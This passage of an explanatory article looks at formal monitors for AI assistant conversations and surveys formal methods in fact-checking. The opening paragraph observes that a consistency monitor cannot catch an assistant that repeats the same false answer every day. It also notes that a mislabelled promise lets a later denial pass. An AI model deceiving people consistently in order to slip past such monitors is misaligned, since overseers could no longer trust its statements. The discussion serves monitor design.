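If Wednesday's message also said that Monday's answer was wrong, the stored value would change to "no" and the message would pass. The assistant can therefore correct itself, but only if it says that its earlier answer was wrong. The monitor can't determine which of the two answers is true, and an assistant that repeated the same false answer every day would never break the rule.

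A language model could also read the whole conversation and look for contradictions. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested how well models judge such rules on artificial sequences of events. Their accuracy fell as the relevant events moved further apart, and as the number of rules or propositions grew. The paper left its formal monitor, TRAC, out of the comparison because TRAC makes no mistakes if its labels are correct. In a real conversation, something has to assign those labels. If it fails to label "five of your days will still be there in January" as a promise, the monitor will accept the later denial. The monitor also has no record of a promise made by telephone.

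Temporal rules can also apply to planned actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extracts requirements from a user's request, writes them in temporal logic, and verifies that an agent's plan satisfies them.

### What fact-checkers have and what they lack

Conversation monitors are still only a proposal for fact-checking. Kekatos and colleagues classified 121 works available by the end of August 2026. In 30, researchers applied a formal method directly to fact-checking or a related problem such as disinformation. Another 57 described methods from other fields that might be useful, and the other 34 provided background, such as regulations and test sets.

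| What the work formalises | Applied directly | Available from other fields | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims and evidence | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| Reasoning from evidence to a verdict | 9 | 21 | 7 |
| The checking system itself | 4 | 21 | 13 |
| The spread of claims among people | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Legal obligations | 0 | 1 | 4 |

All five works on runtime monitoring of the checking system come from other fields. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) proposes using language models to help monitors predict violations, but reports no experiments.

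The 30 works counted as "applied directly" include research prototypes, so not all of them are in use by newsrooms. One of them, VeriFin, uses an SMT solver to check financial claims against companies' filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods compared with it accepted between 6 and 92. The survey does not report VeriFin's recall, so it is unclear how many correct claims it rejected. Another system, ProoFVer, bases its verdict solely on a series of small changes to the wording, each labelled with a logical relation. It displays this series as its explanation, so readers see the actual basis of the verdict. A chain of thought does not guarantee this.

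None of the usual fact-checking tests that Kekatos and colleagues list measures whether a system derives its verdict correctly, so a system that proves its verdict scores the same as one that guesses the same label.

The survey also compares automated systems with the routine of professional fact-checkers, which it divides into nine stages, from monitoring public debate to intervening against false claims. Automated systems regularly match new claims with old ones and write justifications, but they have no formal criterion for doing either correctly. Kekatos and colleagues found no formal specification for two other stages, writing a claim in a checkable form and correcting a published verdict.

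They illustrate the first problem with the claim "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025." Before anyone can check it, someone has to decide which population, dates and measure it refers to, and which edition of the statistics to use. For example, a fall in the rate from 5.0% to 4.5% is 10% in relative terms, but only half a percentage point. Once these details are decided, a solver can easily verify the arithmetic. Existing systems can replace a word such as "it" with the thing it refers to, but this doesn't settle the dates or the measure.

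The second problem arises if the statistics office later revises 4.5% to 4.7%. The fall is then only 6%, and a published verdict of "true" needs correcting, along with any other verdict that relied on the old figure. Fact-checkers make these corrections by hand. Since the 1980s, logicians have studied the similar problem of how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it, which they call belief revision. One version allows for new information that is too unreliable to accept.

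Kekatos and colleagues found no work that applies belief revision to a collection of published fact-checks. They followed citations instead of searching exhaustively, and caution that they may have missed such work. Belief revision would cover only part of the task, because a newsroom must also keep earlier versions, record where each change came from and follow its own editorial rules.
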